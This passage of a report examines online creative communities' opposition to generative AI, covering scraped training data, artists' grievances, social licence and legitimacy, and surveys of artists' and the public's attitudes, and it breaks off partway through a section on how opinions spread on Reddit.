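# How online creative communities form opinions about AI, and what their opposition means for the legitimacy of AI governance

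## The communities, the dispute and the terms used to judge it

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing work. Since 2022 they have met steady opposition in online creative communities, where people make, share, commission and discuss creative work as professionals, hobbyists or fans. Members object both to what the systems produce and to the data used to train them. Developers gathered most of this training data by scraping, which means automatically copying works and posts from websites, usually without asking the people who made them. Companies and governments are now writing the rules for that copying, and many of the people whose work the companies copied want a say in them.

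### How models learn from scraped work

Image models are trained on pictures paired with descriptions. The best-documented source is LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion such pairs that a nonprofit group released in 2022. According to *LAION Roars*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, volunteers ran a script over Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to find images with alt text, the short description that a site attaches to a picture. They then kept the pairs that scored high enough on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Stability AI, a British company, used the dataset to train its image generator Stable Diffusion.

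In training, the developer adds random noise to a picture, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's numerical weights. After enough adjustments, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture that fits a new caption. Captions often include the artist's name, so the name can work as an instruction. *A Shift In Artistic Practices through Artificial Intelligence* (Tatar, Ericson and colleagues, 2024) describes how, by 2022, users were routinely typing in the name of the American illustrator James Gurney to get pictures in his style.

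Text models learn by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in existing writing. Rickard (2022), in *LAION, The Pile, and more datasets*, put Common Crawl at 3.15 billion pages and noted that OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on it. Many music models learn in a similar way from recordings that developers first convert into sequences of codes. Commercial music companies have disclosed little about their sources.

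A trained model is a set of weights, not a folder of pictures, and developers cite this when they compare it to a student who has looked at many paintings. Artists reply that somebody had to copy the paintings to produce the weights. Both descriptions are accurate, which is one reason the argument has lasted.

Visual artists felt the effects of generative AI before most other workers. They had already posted finished, labelled work publicly to find clients. Stable Diffusion was free and ran on a good home computer. A buyer can judge an illustration at a glance, so a generated one can replace it without the checking that generated software or legal advice would need. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) describes a paradox in which artists are both the main authors of the training data and the people most exposed to competition from the models.

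### What members of each community depend on

ArtStation and DeviantArt are portfolio sites. ArtStation's users include many professionals in games and film, who depend on art directors finding them. DeviantArt, which opened in 2000, has a broader population of hobbyists, students and fan artists, who depend mainly on an audience. On both sites, an image has to be public, large enough to judge and well tagged, which also makes it useful as training data.

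Painters and novelists look for critique and advice on Reddit, a site divided into topic forums called subreddits. Few of them earn anything from a post. They depend on other members to spend time on their work, and on volunteer moderators, who decide what may appear. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists who refuse generative AI, notes that moderators of art forums are increasingly restricting AI-generated content.

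Money matters even less in fan fiction. A nonprofit organisation runs Archive of Our Own, the best-known archive, on donations and without advertising. Writers give their stories away and get comments and thanks in return. Tumblr, a blogging site where users share fan art, has similar customs, and artists there depend on their names staying attached to their pictures as others repost them. The anger in such places is better explained by companies selling products built from work that people gave away on other terms. Lost income can explain little of it.

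In commission markets, by contrast, a client describes a picture, often of a character the client invented, and pays an artist to draw it. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (Shen, Carrera and colleagues, 2026) lists the main venues as marketplaces such as Fiverr, VGen, Skeb, Pixiv and, in China, Mihuashi, along with private arrangements on X, Bluesky, Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The study interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community that commissions anime-style characters for purposes such as birthdays and avatars. Clients there pay for the artist's effort and the conversation as well as the file. Artists with larger followings can charge more, and members expect artists to oppose AI publicly. The trade depends on clients believing that a person drew the picture, which they usually cannot check.

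Mastodon and Bluesky are decentralised platforms, meaning social networks built on open protocols so that no single company has to hold all the accounts and posts. Artists there depend on followings they can, at least in principle, take elsewhere. One illustrator may have a portfolio on ArtStation, a commission queue on VGen and an account on Bluesky, so artists carry opinions from one platform to another.

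### The grievances

Campaigners usually demand "consent, credit and compensation" as a set. Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 for the protection of Indigenous peoples' cultural property, and artists later adopted it. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) asked 20 designers, writers and programmers about each part and found that the three don't always go together. The sample is small and mixes salaried programmers with freelance illustrators, but the mixture makes the differences visible.

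Almost all of them wanted someone to ask before training a model on their work. Some doubted that asking would be enough. A software engineer at a large company said that employees could not really refuse. Others were relaxed about training only because the tools were still weak, which suggests that permission given once, early on, may not reflect what the person wants five years later. The main practical dispute is whether a developer may use work unless its author objects (opt-out) or only if its author agrees (opt-in). Gurney asked that artists be "allowed to opt-in or opt-out", while Tatar and colleagues doubt that Stability AI can fully honour its own opt-out, since copies and remixes of popular work are all over the internet.

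Some interviewees wanted credit. Others thought they were too little known for it to matter, thought it belonged to their employer, or feared having their names on whatever strangers might generate, such as far-right propaganda.

All 20 participants in Kyi and colleagues' study wanted compensation. Many employees felt that a salary covered the use of their work while they stayed in the job, but not after they left. Several felt differently about personal projects, for which money might not be enough.

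Lost work is a separate complaint from unpaid training, though the two often appear together. A company could license every picture it trains on and still take commissions away from illustrators. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, cites research by Lu in which clients used AI's efficiency to push down rates, with freelancers and beginners hit hardest. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), citing Bird, reports that market pressure leads some artists to adopt tools they personally oppose. Some artists are also imitated directly. The British watercolourist Matty Burnham told CNN, in *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook over fears AI will steal their work* (2026), that an account impersonating him had made AI versions of his paintings and listed them on fake shop profiles. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026)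 that the New York artist Andrew Scott wrote to an imitator who admitted starting from Scott's paintings, and that one of the resulting videos had 50 million views.

Complaints about flooding are more about the places where people find and share images than about the images themselves. Designers who pay for image libraries told Kyi and colleagues that generated images were spreading through the libraries and lowering their quality. On a forum or portfolio site, generated images take up viewers' attention, since a person can post far more of them in a day than anyone can draw.

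Artists resent being falsely accused by other artists of using AI. People are bad at telling generated images from drawn ones. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12,500 participants were right about 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Yet accusations are common, and an artist who kept no record of the work in progress has little evidence to rebut them. One accused artist interviewed by Shen and colleagues later reported cyberbullying to the police.

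Distrust of large companies affects the communities' other views on AI. Tatar and colleagues note that a few firms host or maintain most of the tools, and that platforms write their terms of service without input from the artists who must accept them. In October 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, proposed terms for business accounts that would have let it "use any content" from those businesses' own websites (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). Meta soon deleted the word "train" from the proposal, but lawyers still read it as permission for broad scraping (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*).

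"Anti-AI sentiment" can therefore mean hostility to the technology, to the companies that make it or to the people who use it, and someone can hold one of these views without the others. The Chinese clients whom Shen and colleagues studied cared mainly about artists misrepresenting their labour, and community members disagreed about whether using AI for brainstorming or pose references even counted as AI use. Not all artists object to AI. The musician Holly Herndon trained a model on her own voice, invited others to perform with it and set up a scheme to share the profits. Isaiah Steinfeld, a designer who uses AI and sits on the board of an American design association, argues in the report by 凤凰网 that protecting artists is compatible with embracing the technology, since creators can still register copyright, demand takedowns and sue. AI companies stress that their training material was publicly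 available. Most of it was, but that does not resolve the questions of legality and consent.

### Timeline

- August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, a few months after OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney reached their first users.
- December 2022: ArtStation users cover the site with "No AI" images.
- January 2023: three artists sue Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.
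- May to November 2023: Hollywood writers, then actors, strike, partly over AI.
- November 2024: a machine-learning engineer publishes a dataset of one million Bluesky posts and withdraws it after complaints.
- December 2024: the British government opens a consultation on copyright and AI, with an opt-out rule as its preferred option.
- September 2025: Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agrees to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a suit over pirated books.
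- October to November 2026: artists stop posting on Meta's platforms from 30 October to 6 November, while publishers, courts and regulators also press the company; by 5 November Meta has paused its new terms indefinitely.

### Governance, social licence and legitimacy

AI governance covers both public law, such as copyright statutes and the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and the rules that companies set for themselves, such as terms of service and opt-out schemes. The company rules often affect artists more.

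A social licence is the informal acceptance by affected people that lets a company operate without costly resistance. It is separate from legal permission, so a bar licensed to open until two in the morning can still lose its social licence if the neighbours call the police every weekend and object to every renewal. Mining made the phrase popular, and most accounts credit it to Jim Cooney, a Canadian mining executive who used it in March 1997. *The Social Licence to Operate* explains his reasoning that local communities could disrupt a mine, or impose serious costs on it, even when the company had its permits. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, shows that Cooney did not invent the phrase. A Shell director and an Australian banker both used it in 1996, and a British business inquiry had used "licence to operate" in the same sense by 1993.

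Later writers tried to measure social license. Boutilier and Thomson, in *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, asked people with a stake in one mine how far they agreed with about two dozen statements, on a five-point scale. After surveys in several countries, Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, reduced the statements to 12 whose ratings were statistically consistent with one another. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, followed an Australian mining region over time and found that trust between company and community was crucial to getting and keeping acceptance.

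Vanclay thinks that nobody should measure acceptance at all, because it changes continually and belongs to the community, so a company cannot declare that it has been accepted. He adds that protest shows a company lacks a social licence, but silence does not show that it has one. This matters for scraping, because most authors never learned that anyone had used their work. The mining model also fits AI imperfectly because a researcher can survey a mine's neighbours, whereas the people affected by a dataset of several billion images live everywhere, and anyone who lists them must decide who counts as affected.

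Legitimacy is the quality of a rule or rule-maker that gives people reason to accept it even when they dislike the result. A footballer who thinks a penalty was wrong but still walks back to the goal line is treating the referee as legitimate. The standard definition for organisations, from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), is a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values and beliefs of its society. Because this definition depends on perception, an organisation can break its society's norms and remain legitimate as long as nobody notices. Scraping before 2022 seems to be an example. Whether people *ought* to accept a rule is a separate question, which opinion surveys alone cannot answer.

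Political scientists divide legitimacy by its source. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union, Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from having a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Tenants who voted on their building's rule about pets have an input reason to follow it, even if they lost. A water company's managers have output legitimacy when people accept their authority because the water is clean and cheap, though hardly anyone votes for them.

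Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in 2013. It depends on whether the procedure that turns people's input into results is open, fair and accountable, and whether officials listen to those it affects. A student who fails an exam has this kind of reason to accept the mark if the examiners published the criteria, marked without seeing names and heard appeals. Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other, so good results may compensate for people having little say. Throughput works differently. Good procedure mostly goes unnoticed and does little to make up for weak input or poor results, but a secretive or biased procedure can discredit both a fair vote and a good result.

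## What surveys of artists and of the public find

Whether AI companies have a social licence, and whether the rules on training data are legitimate, depends partly on how many artists object and how strongly. Surveys of artists by university researchers, trade bodies and software companies have found everything from almost total rejection of AI to almost universal use. Much of that range comes from differences in whom they surveyed and what they asked.

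### Two surveys of artists

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*. Anyone who had earned money from visual art could take part, so the sample includes illustrators, graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists. Three quarters of the respondents made their living mainly from art. Among all respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, 92% strongly, and 85% never used it in their work.

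Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 of the 378 respondents by handing out flyers at an artists' convention and asking trusted artists to pass the survey on. The other 343 responded to a call that artists in Jiang's network shared on Bluesky, Twitter, Tumblr, Discord and Instagram. Those recruited through social media had to send evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link. This kept out bots and impostors but could not make the sample representative of the profession. No one was paid to respond.

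The detailed answers are more varied than the headline figures. About 90% thought generative AI had reduced their opportunities to earn, but only 54% thought it had reduced their income, and 43% were neutral on that. Clients and bosses were split about evenly between encouraging AI, discouraging it and doing neither. Private customers and publishers tended to discourage it, and some illustrators chose their clients on that basis. Corporate employers pushed it more often. One artist's boss had announced that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". An illustrator and printer thought the spread of generated images had brought in customers who wanted handmade things. About 17% felt positive about the future of their careers.

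Artists were much more divided in an earlier survey, published by Juniper Lovato and colleagues in 2024. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein selected the 252 respondents who were practising artists living in the United States. About 61% of these agreed that AI art models were a threat to art workers, and 46% agreed that they were a positive development. Fifty-five people (22%) agreed with both statements, while only 60 saw AI purely as a threat and 44 saw it as purely positive. The artists agreed more about disclosure, with 81% wanting developers to reveal what art they had trained their models on.

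The most common full set of answers, given by 18 of the 252 artists, would surprise a reader of campaign material. These artists thought AI was both a threat and useful, wanted disclosure, believed that artists should own what the models produce, and would have donated their own work as training data.

The difference in wording explains some of the gap between the two surveys. Jiang and colleagues asked how much people liked or disliked generative AI, which required a single overall rating. Lovato's respondents could agree with both a favorable and an unfavorable statement about it. An illustrator who uses a model for rough sketches and also expects it to take her clients would agree with both, and might still choose "dislike" in Jiang's survey.

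The artists also differed. Lovato's American group contained 108 painters, 49 photographers and only 6 illustrators. Most of the people Jiang and colleagues quote are illustrators and designers, who sell images to order and so compete directly with image generators. Painters who sell canvases have less to fear from them. Artists in the later survey had also had more time to lose work to AI.

Recruitment probably matters most. Hostility to AI is common on Bluesky and Tumblr, and people who heard about the survey there had often heard about it from other artists. Jiang and colleagues also expect that presenting the survey as a study of effects on the workplace drew in people with strong or negative experiences and put off those with neutral or positive ones.

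### How much selection bias could explain

Selection bias distorts a survey's results when people with some views are more likely than others to join the sample. Simple arithmetic shows how large this bias would have to be here.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 artists strongly dislike generative AI. If 40% of them answer a survey, and only 5% of the other 400 do, the researchers receive 240 answers from the first group and 20 from the second. Strong dislike then makes up 92% of the sample, although the true figure is 60%. The researchers would receive the same 240 and 20 answers if 800 of the artists strongly disliked it, and 30% of them answered while 10% of the rest did. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which of the two populations they came from.

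If a share *p* of all artists strongly dislikes AI, and these artists are *r* times as likely as others to respond, they make up *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*) of the sample. Setting this fraction to 92% gives the *r* needed for each possible *p*.

| True share who strongly dislike AI | How many times likelier they must be to respond |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 |
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |

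Small differences in who takes part in a survey multiply. If critics of AI are twice as likely as other artists to use networks like Bluesky, twice as likely to follow the people who share the survey, and twice as likely to spend unpaid time filling it in, they are eight times as likely to end up in the sample. That ratio would have to exceed 11.5 for strong dislike to be a minority view among artists, which would happen if critics were about 2.3 times as likely at each of the three steps.

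The true ratio is unknown. Artists passed the invitation from account to account, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and there is no response rate. Some evidence suggests a bias toward critics. The recruitment material for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* invited attitudes "positive or negative", but most responses came from critics. On a five-point scale, participants' median attitude was "dislike", and their median frequency of use was "never". Selection can also bias results in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the artists most critical of AI avoid studies about using it, in which case research on AI tools for artists would make the profession look friendlier to AI than it is.

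### Surveys by artists' own organisations

Trade bodies know how many members they have, so their surveys sometimes come with a response rate. The Association of Photographers, a mainly British body, has about 3,000 professional members. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that 20% of them, or around 600, answered the association's 2026 survey, and that 58% of those who answered had lost commissioned work to generative AI. If none of the 2,400 members who did not reply had lost any, the figure for all members would be about 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range, and photographers who have just lost a client have more reason to reply than those who haven't.

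Much the same caution applies to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey of British illustrators. Its recruitment page, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, told readers that political change in Britain made this an important moment to show decision-makers what was happening, and that the data would go into the association's reports. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 that draws on the trade magazine The Bookseller, gives the results. Among 549 illustrators, 46% had lost work because a client chose generative AI, compared with 32% in 2025. If the same kinds of people answered in both years, the rise is better evidence than either figure, because a constant bias largely cancels out. But if illustrators who had lost work were more eager to answer in 2026 than in 2025, some of the rise comes from who responded.

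Some of the other answers are harder to dismiss because they describe things illustrators see directly. Clients had included generated images in briefs or mood boards for 62% of respondents, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw such images. In addition, 31% had been pressed to accept lower fees, and 27% to deliver faster. Lost commissions are harder to observe because clients who never call don't usually explain why, so illustrators may miss some losses to AI and wrongly blame AI for others. The association itself cautions against blaming AI for all the trade's troubles, since the economy was weak and creative budgets had been shrinking for years.

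Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half said they had lost £2,500 or more over the previous 12 months, and nearly a quarter said £10,000 or more. These figures exclude illustrators who lost nothing or could not say, so they don't describe the average illustrator.

In January 2026 five bodies representing performers, musicians, authors, illustrators and photographers combined their surveys in a report called *Brave New World?*. The Stage's *On the brink* dates the surveys to between 2023 and 2025. The musicians' figures came from the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' from the union Equity. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* puts the number of creators at more than 10,000. A sample that large reduces random error but not any bias the five surveys share, and the organisations published the report to demand legislation.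 The case for a law on consent doesn't depend on the exact share of members who lost work, so campaigners could be more careful with these numbers than they usually are without weakening that case.

The organisations' members agree almost completely that AI training should require permission, but not about what should follow it. Among the illustrators, 98% thought companies should get permission before training on copyrighted work. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 89.9% of the photographers were not interested in licensing their pictures for machine learning. Authors were more open to a deal. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, heard from 13,574 members, a far larger sample than any other here. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that most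 would accept training on their work under certain conditions, with 91% wanting permission, 96% fair payment and 87% credit. About 81% would welcome a collective licence. The society would presumably run such a licence, so it has an interest in that answer, but the contrast with the photographers is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference. Licensing may help AI replace commercial photographers, while novelists can license their work and keep selling novels.

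Novelists, however, are worried about the future. Clementine Collett, of the University of Cambridge and the Institute for the Future of Work, published a study of British fiction in November 2025, and *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) sets out her recommendations. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 51% of published novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and that 39% had already lost income, some of it from other jobs that support novel writing. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025), the report of another academic project that year, found that British creative workers also feared for their jobs and wanted better regulation. University researchers, who have less at stake in such results than unions do, found the same worries.

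### Surveys that companies paid for

Companies that sell tools and materials to creative workers report very different results. Their surveys usually cover "creatives" or "creators", which are broader groups than artists.

May (2026), *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, describes a survey by Envato, which sells templates and stock images. Net Influencer's *Over 90 Percent of Creators Use AI as Licensing Gaps Persist* covers a survey by Epidemic Sound, a music licensing company. Sapio Research interviewed people in Britain and the United States for that survey in March and April 2026. The table also includes the university survey and a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, reported in The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*.

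| Who ran it | Who answered | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon researchers (Jiang and colleagues) | 378 verified visual artists | 15% ever use generative AI in their work |
| Society of Authors (The Bookseller) | 787 writers, translators and illustrators | 37% of translators and 25% of non-fiction writers have used it |
| Envato (May) | 1,033 creatives | 58% use AI every day |
| Epidemic Sound (Net Influencer) | 3,000 professional content creators | 94% use AI tools |

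A professional video maker who uses software to transcribe speech belongs in the last row, and an illustrator who refuses to update Photoshop belongs in the first. Neither figure is wrong, but a politician who quotes either one as what "creatives" do will mislead people. The wider definition also raises reported use because "AI tools" can include products that generate nothing.

High use also doesn't mean approval. In Epidemic Sound's survey, 89% felt some pressure to adopt AI to stay competitive. In Envato's survey, only about a quarter reported any financial benefit, and more than half did not tell clients that they used it. The design magazine Creative Boom ran a survey in 2026, and *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) describes a profession that uses AI tools it does not trust. Chatfield (2026), a cartoonist who wrote about the results, gives the sample as 882 creative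 professionals, mostly in Britain and the United States.

Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, sorted them into four groups, and put most of them between the enthusiasts and the opponents. That finding suits Adobe, which sells image software with generative features, because undecided people are its likeliest new customers. The youngest creatives were the least excited about AI, which does not suit a company that wants to sell to them, while mid-career professionals were among the most enthusiastic. Adobe links comfort with AI to professional confidence and stability more than to age. Foley's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (2026) reports higher adoption among those who could "afford to take the risk".

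Creative workers also distinguish between AI assistance and replacement by AI. In a survey of 1,792 creative professionals by Uppbeat, another supplier of material for videos, 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, while nearly 60% were willing to use AI tools in their work (Interspace Music, *Uppbeat Creator Report 2026*). This result is consistent with both the low and the high figures in the table.

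### Differences between tools, trades and countries

Artists who object to image generators don't always object to chatbots. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ORIBA*, asked 14 artists who draw their own original characters to rate text AI and image AI from 1 to 5 before trying a chatbot that plays the character. Text AI averaged 4.07 and image AI 3.07. Nobody rated text AI below 3. Ratings of image AI ran from 1 to 5, and 5 of the 14 artists were negative about it.

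Consent alone cannot explain that difference, because developers scraped text as well as pictures. One participant who objected that image models contained unauthorised work still found text AI useful. Sun and colleagues suggest that visual style, built up over years, is personal in a way that a character's dialogue is not. But their fourteen participants had volunteered to test an AI chatbot, so they were likely to favour text AI. Among Jiang and colleagues' respondents, 88% never used image AI and 85% never used any generative AI, so only about 3% avoided image AI but used another kind.

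Attitudes to AI also vary by task. In Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*, 84.8% of American creative professionals felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming, the highest share for any task. The Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative work in the age of generative AI* finds that artists use AI mostly for ideas, drafts and basic chores, and that its results on working life depend on how "artist" is defined.

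In the Society of Authors' 2024 survey, a third of translators had lost work to AI, compared with a quarter of illustrators, yet translators were the most likely to use it and illustrators the least. Exposure to competition from AI therefore does not by itself predict refusal to use it. *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (downthetubes, 2024) notes that the survey went to the society's 12,500 members and to other authors, so the 787 replies represent a response rate of at most about 6%.

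Comparisons between countries are weaker still. *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* (2026), a brief news summary, reports that about 12% of Japanese creatives had lost income, according to a survey by the Freelance League of Japan. That is far below the 46% for British illustrators, but the Japanese figure is for lost income and the British one is for lost jobs, and the two organisations surveyed different mixes of trades. Jiang and colleagues had only 10 respondents in East and South East Asia, so their survey cannot show whether Asian artists are less hostile.

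### Seventeen Chinese painters over five years

Asking the same people every year removes some of these difficulties, since any bias in who joined applies to all the years. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* follows 17 Chinese digital painters, 11 professionals and 6 hobbyists, recruited through Chinese social media in 2021. Each year the painters rated twelve statements from 0 to 10 and gave an interview, in return for 40 yuan. The first row below gives their average agreement that they tended to have a positive attitude to using generative AI in creative work. The second gives their average agreement that the copyright and authorship of AI-generated works were important issues needing clarification.

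| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright needs clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

In 2021 the painters knew little about the technology, and one remembered treating it as a toy. Their attitudes worsened in 2022, when generated images filled the sites where they posted, and they began to call the images garbage. Attitudes then recovered quickly as the tools improved and colleagues adopted them. Worry that AI would make everyone's art look alike fell from 7.40 in 2022 to 2.57 in 2024.

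Some painters left the study, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to leave, but this cannot explain the rise. Even if everyone who left had scored 0 in 2025, the average for the original 17 would have been about 6, still far above the 2021 figure.

The second row shows that people can come to like a tool and still firmly believe that the legal questions matter. The statement concerned the copyright and authorship of what AI produces, so the row does not show that the painters objected to training. A painter who wanted clear ownership of her own AI-assisted pictures would also give that statement a 10.

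Among eight painters whose professional or hobbyist status never changed, the five professionals ended up more favourable to AI, averaging close to 8 for positive attitude by 2025, compared with around 6 for the three hobbyists. If people objected in proportion to the income they had at stake, one would expect the professionals to be less favourable. But these groups are tiny, and three of the four painters the study lists as dropping out were professionals.

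An average of 7.57 in China is hard to reconcile with 99% dislike in a mostly American sample taken at about the same time. The Chinese painters had agreed in advance to spend five years talking about generative AI, which would put off committed opponents. Jiang and colleagues recruited through networks that attract such opponents. Working conditions in the two countries' industries may also differ. The Chinese study still shows that opposition can fade among working artists, so a survey from one year doesn't reliably predict what artists will accept later.

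### The general public

Polling organisations can avoid much of the selection problem by choosing respondents at random instead of relying on volunteers. The Pew Research Center recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, 50% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. About 53% expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% expected AI to improve it.

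Americans also have doubts about generated content in particular. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* cites a 2026 survey by the research company Gartner, in which half of American consumers preferred to buy from brands that did not use generative AI in advertising and other messages to customers. Among people born from about 1981 onwards, 57% thought generative AI had made content worse. Earlier research on AI in general pointed to the opposite age pattern. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites 2020 work by Zhang and Dafoe in which older Americans were less supportive of developing AI, and people familiar with it were more supportive. Younger people may see more generated content and so be harder to please.

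The public's opinions and behaviour also diverge. Axios notes that hundreds of millions of people use AI products. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports that people wanted others to disclose such work, but half would not disclose their own.

*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (Lima and Redmiles, 2024) reports an experiment with 432 laypeople. Some used a generative model to make images for a competition with a cash prize, and others judged the results. Participants were most likely to attribute authorship and copyright to the users who had made the images and the artists whose work had trained the model. The people who made images rated their own more highly for quality, creativity and effort, especially when money depended on it. This gives AI users a motive to overstate their share of the credit, but they still recognised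 the artists' share.

### Gender, disability and race

Attitudes to AI also differ between demographic groups, which matters here because some surveys of artists contain unusual mixtures of people. Haimson, Mayworm and colleagues asked 742 people in the United States whether AI in general would improve their lives and work, whether they saw it positively and whether they expected to use it. They combined a nationally representative sample with extra trans, nonbinary, disabled and racial-minority respondents so that each group was large enough to compare, as Haimson (2025) explains in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*.

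Nonbinary people had the most negative attitudes, and trans men and women were also significantly negative. Among participants who were not trans, women were more negative than men. Disabled people were more negative than others, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions. Black participants were more positive than white ones, which surprised the researchers, given the evidence of racial bias in AI systems. Haimson attributes the results for nonbinary and trans people partly to experience, such as facial recognition software that misclassifies trans people. This is plausible, but the survey did not measure the causes of attitudes. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) cites another study, by Ungless and colleagues, with a similar result for trans and nonbinary people.

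In Jiang and colleagues' survey of artists, about two thirds of those who answered the question were LGBTQ+, 19% were trans and 25% were disabled. These shares are far higher than in the general population, so the respondents' demographics, rather than their occupation, could explain part of their hostility to generative AI, but not all of it. About 30 of the 378 artists did not strongly dislike generative AI, while 124 said they were not LGBTQ+. Even if all 30 were among those 124, roughly three quarters of the 124 would still have strongly disliked it.

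It is also unclear whether a balanced sample of artists should match the general population. Jiang and colleagues point out that art is often freelance work done outside an office, which can make it more accessible to disabled people and to those who face discrimination from employers. These artists may have more to lose from AI. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 60% of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others.

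### Where artists and the public agree

Artists and the public agree most closely on disclosure. In the survey of photographers, 96.1% wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated work, and in Pew's 2025 survey, 76% of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Both groups also fail to disclose AI use when disclosure would put them at a disadvantage, as Envato's creatives do with their clients.

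Many laypeople also accept that the artists whose work was used as training data have a claim on the generated images. But they may not share the view of 98% of the surveyed illustrators that developers should have to ask those artists first. Lima and Redmiles asked about ownership of the finished images, and someone could favour giving artists a share of the rights while letting developers train on whatever they find. A payment scheme is therefore likely to win public support more easily than a strict opt-in rule.

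Artists and the public disagree most clearly about whether to use generative AI. Most of the public is wary of it but uses it anyway, as do many people in the wider creative industries. The visual artists whom Jiang and colleagues reached mostly refuse to use it at all, and some consider it a serious offence for a colleague to use it. One scientific illustrator told them that an illustrator in any serious field who was caught with AI art would be blacklisted immediately.

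## How opinions about AI form and spread among artists online

Artists who believe that colleagues would blacklist anyone caught using AI have mostly learned this from other artists. Such opinions tend to develop in four steps. First, something gets people talking, such as the release of a model or a change in a website's terms. Second, they interpret it through their community's existing norms. Third, approval and ridicule from other members strengthen the opinion. Fourth, the opinion becomes a norm, and people who disagree either hide their views or leave. No single study has followed a group of artists through all four steps, so the evidence for each comes from different communities, with the least evidence for the last.

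### Events that start the argument

Some people start paying attention to AI when they find their own work in a dataset. *FicSim* (2025), a paper presenting a collection of fan fiction for testing software, describes fan communities' dismay at learning that Common Crawl datasets contained some of their stories. Changes to terms of service can have a similar effect, as Meta's did in October 2026. So can a stranger's dataset, like the one of a million Bluesky posts. Model releases are easier to study because their dates are public and they affect many communities at once.

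Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, examined how such events affected conversation on Reddit. They collected 122,506 conversations, each a post and its comments, from 80 subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. Reddit supplied the data through its programme for researchers, and the team kept English posts that contained AI-related words. Some of the subreddits are for drawing, illustration, comics or photography, while others, such as r/StableDiffusion, r/midjourney and r/ChatGPT, are for users of AI tools.

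To sort the conversations, two researchers first read 900 of them and settled on eight themes. They practised on 200 until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then tested several automatic classifiers against the human labels, using 600 conversations for training and 300 for testing. Hand-written search rules got 32.5% right. The best classifier, which used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.5, got 81% right and did especially well on practical tool talk and on ethics. Its accuracy was 56% without the automated comments that bots leave under posts. A bot's request for the prompt behind a picture, for example, indicates what kind of post it is, so the classifier may do worse in art forums that have no such bots.

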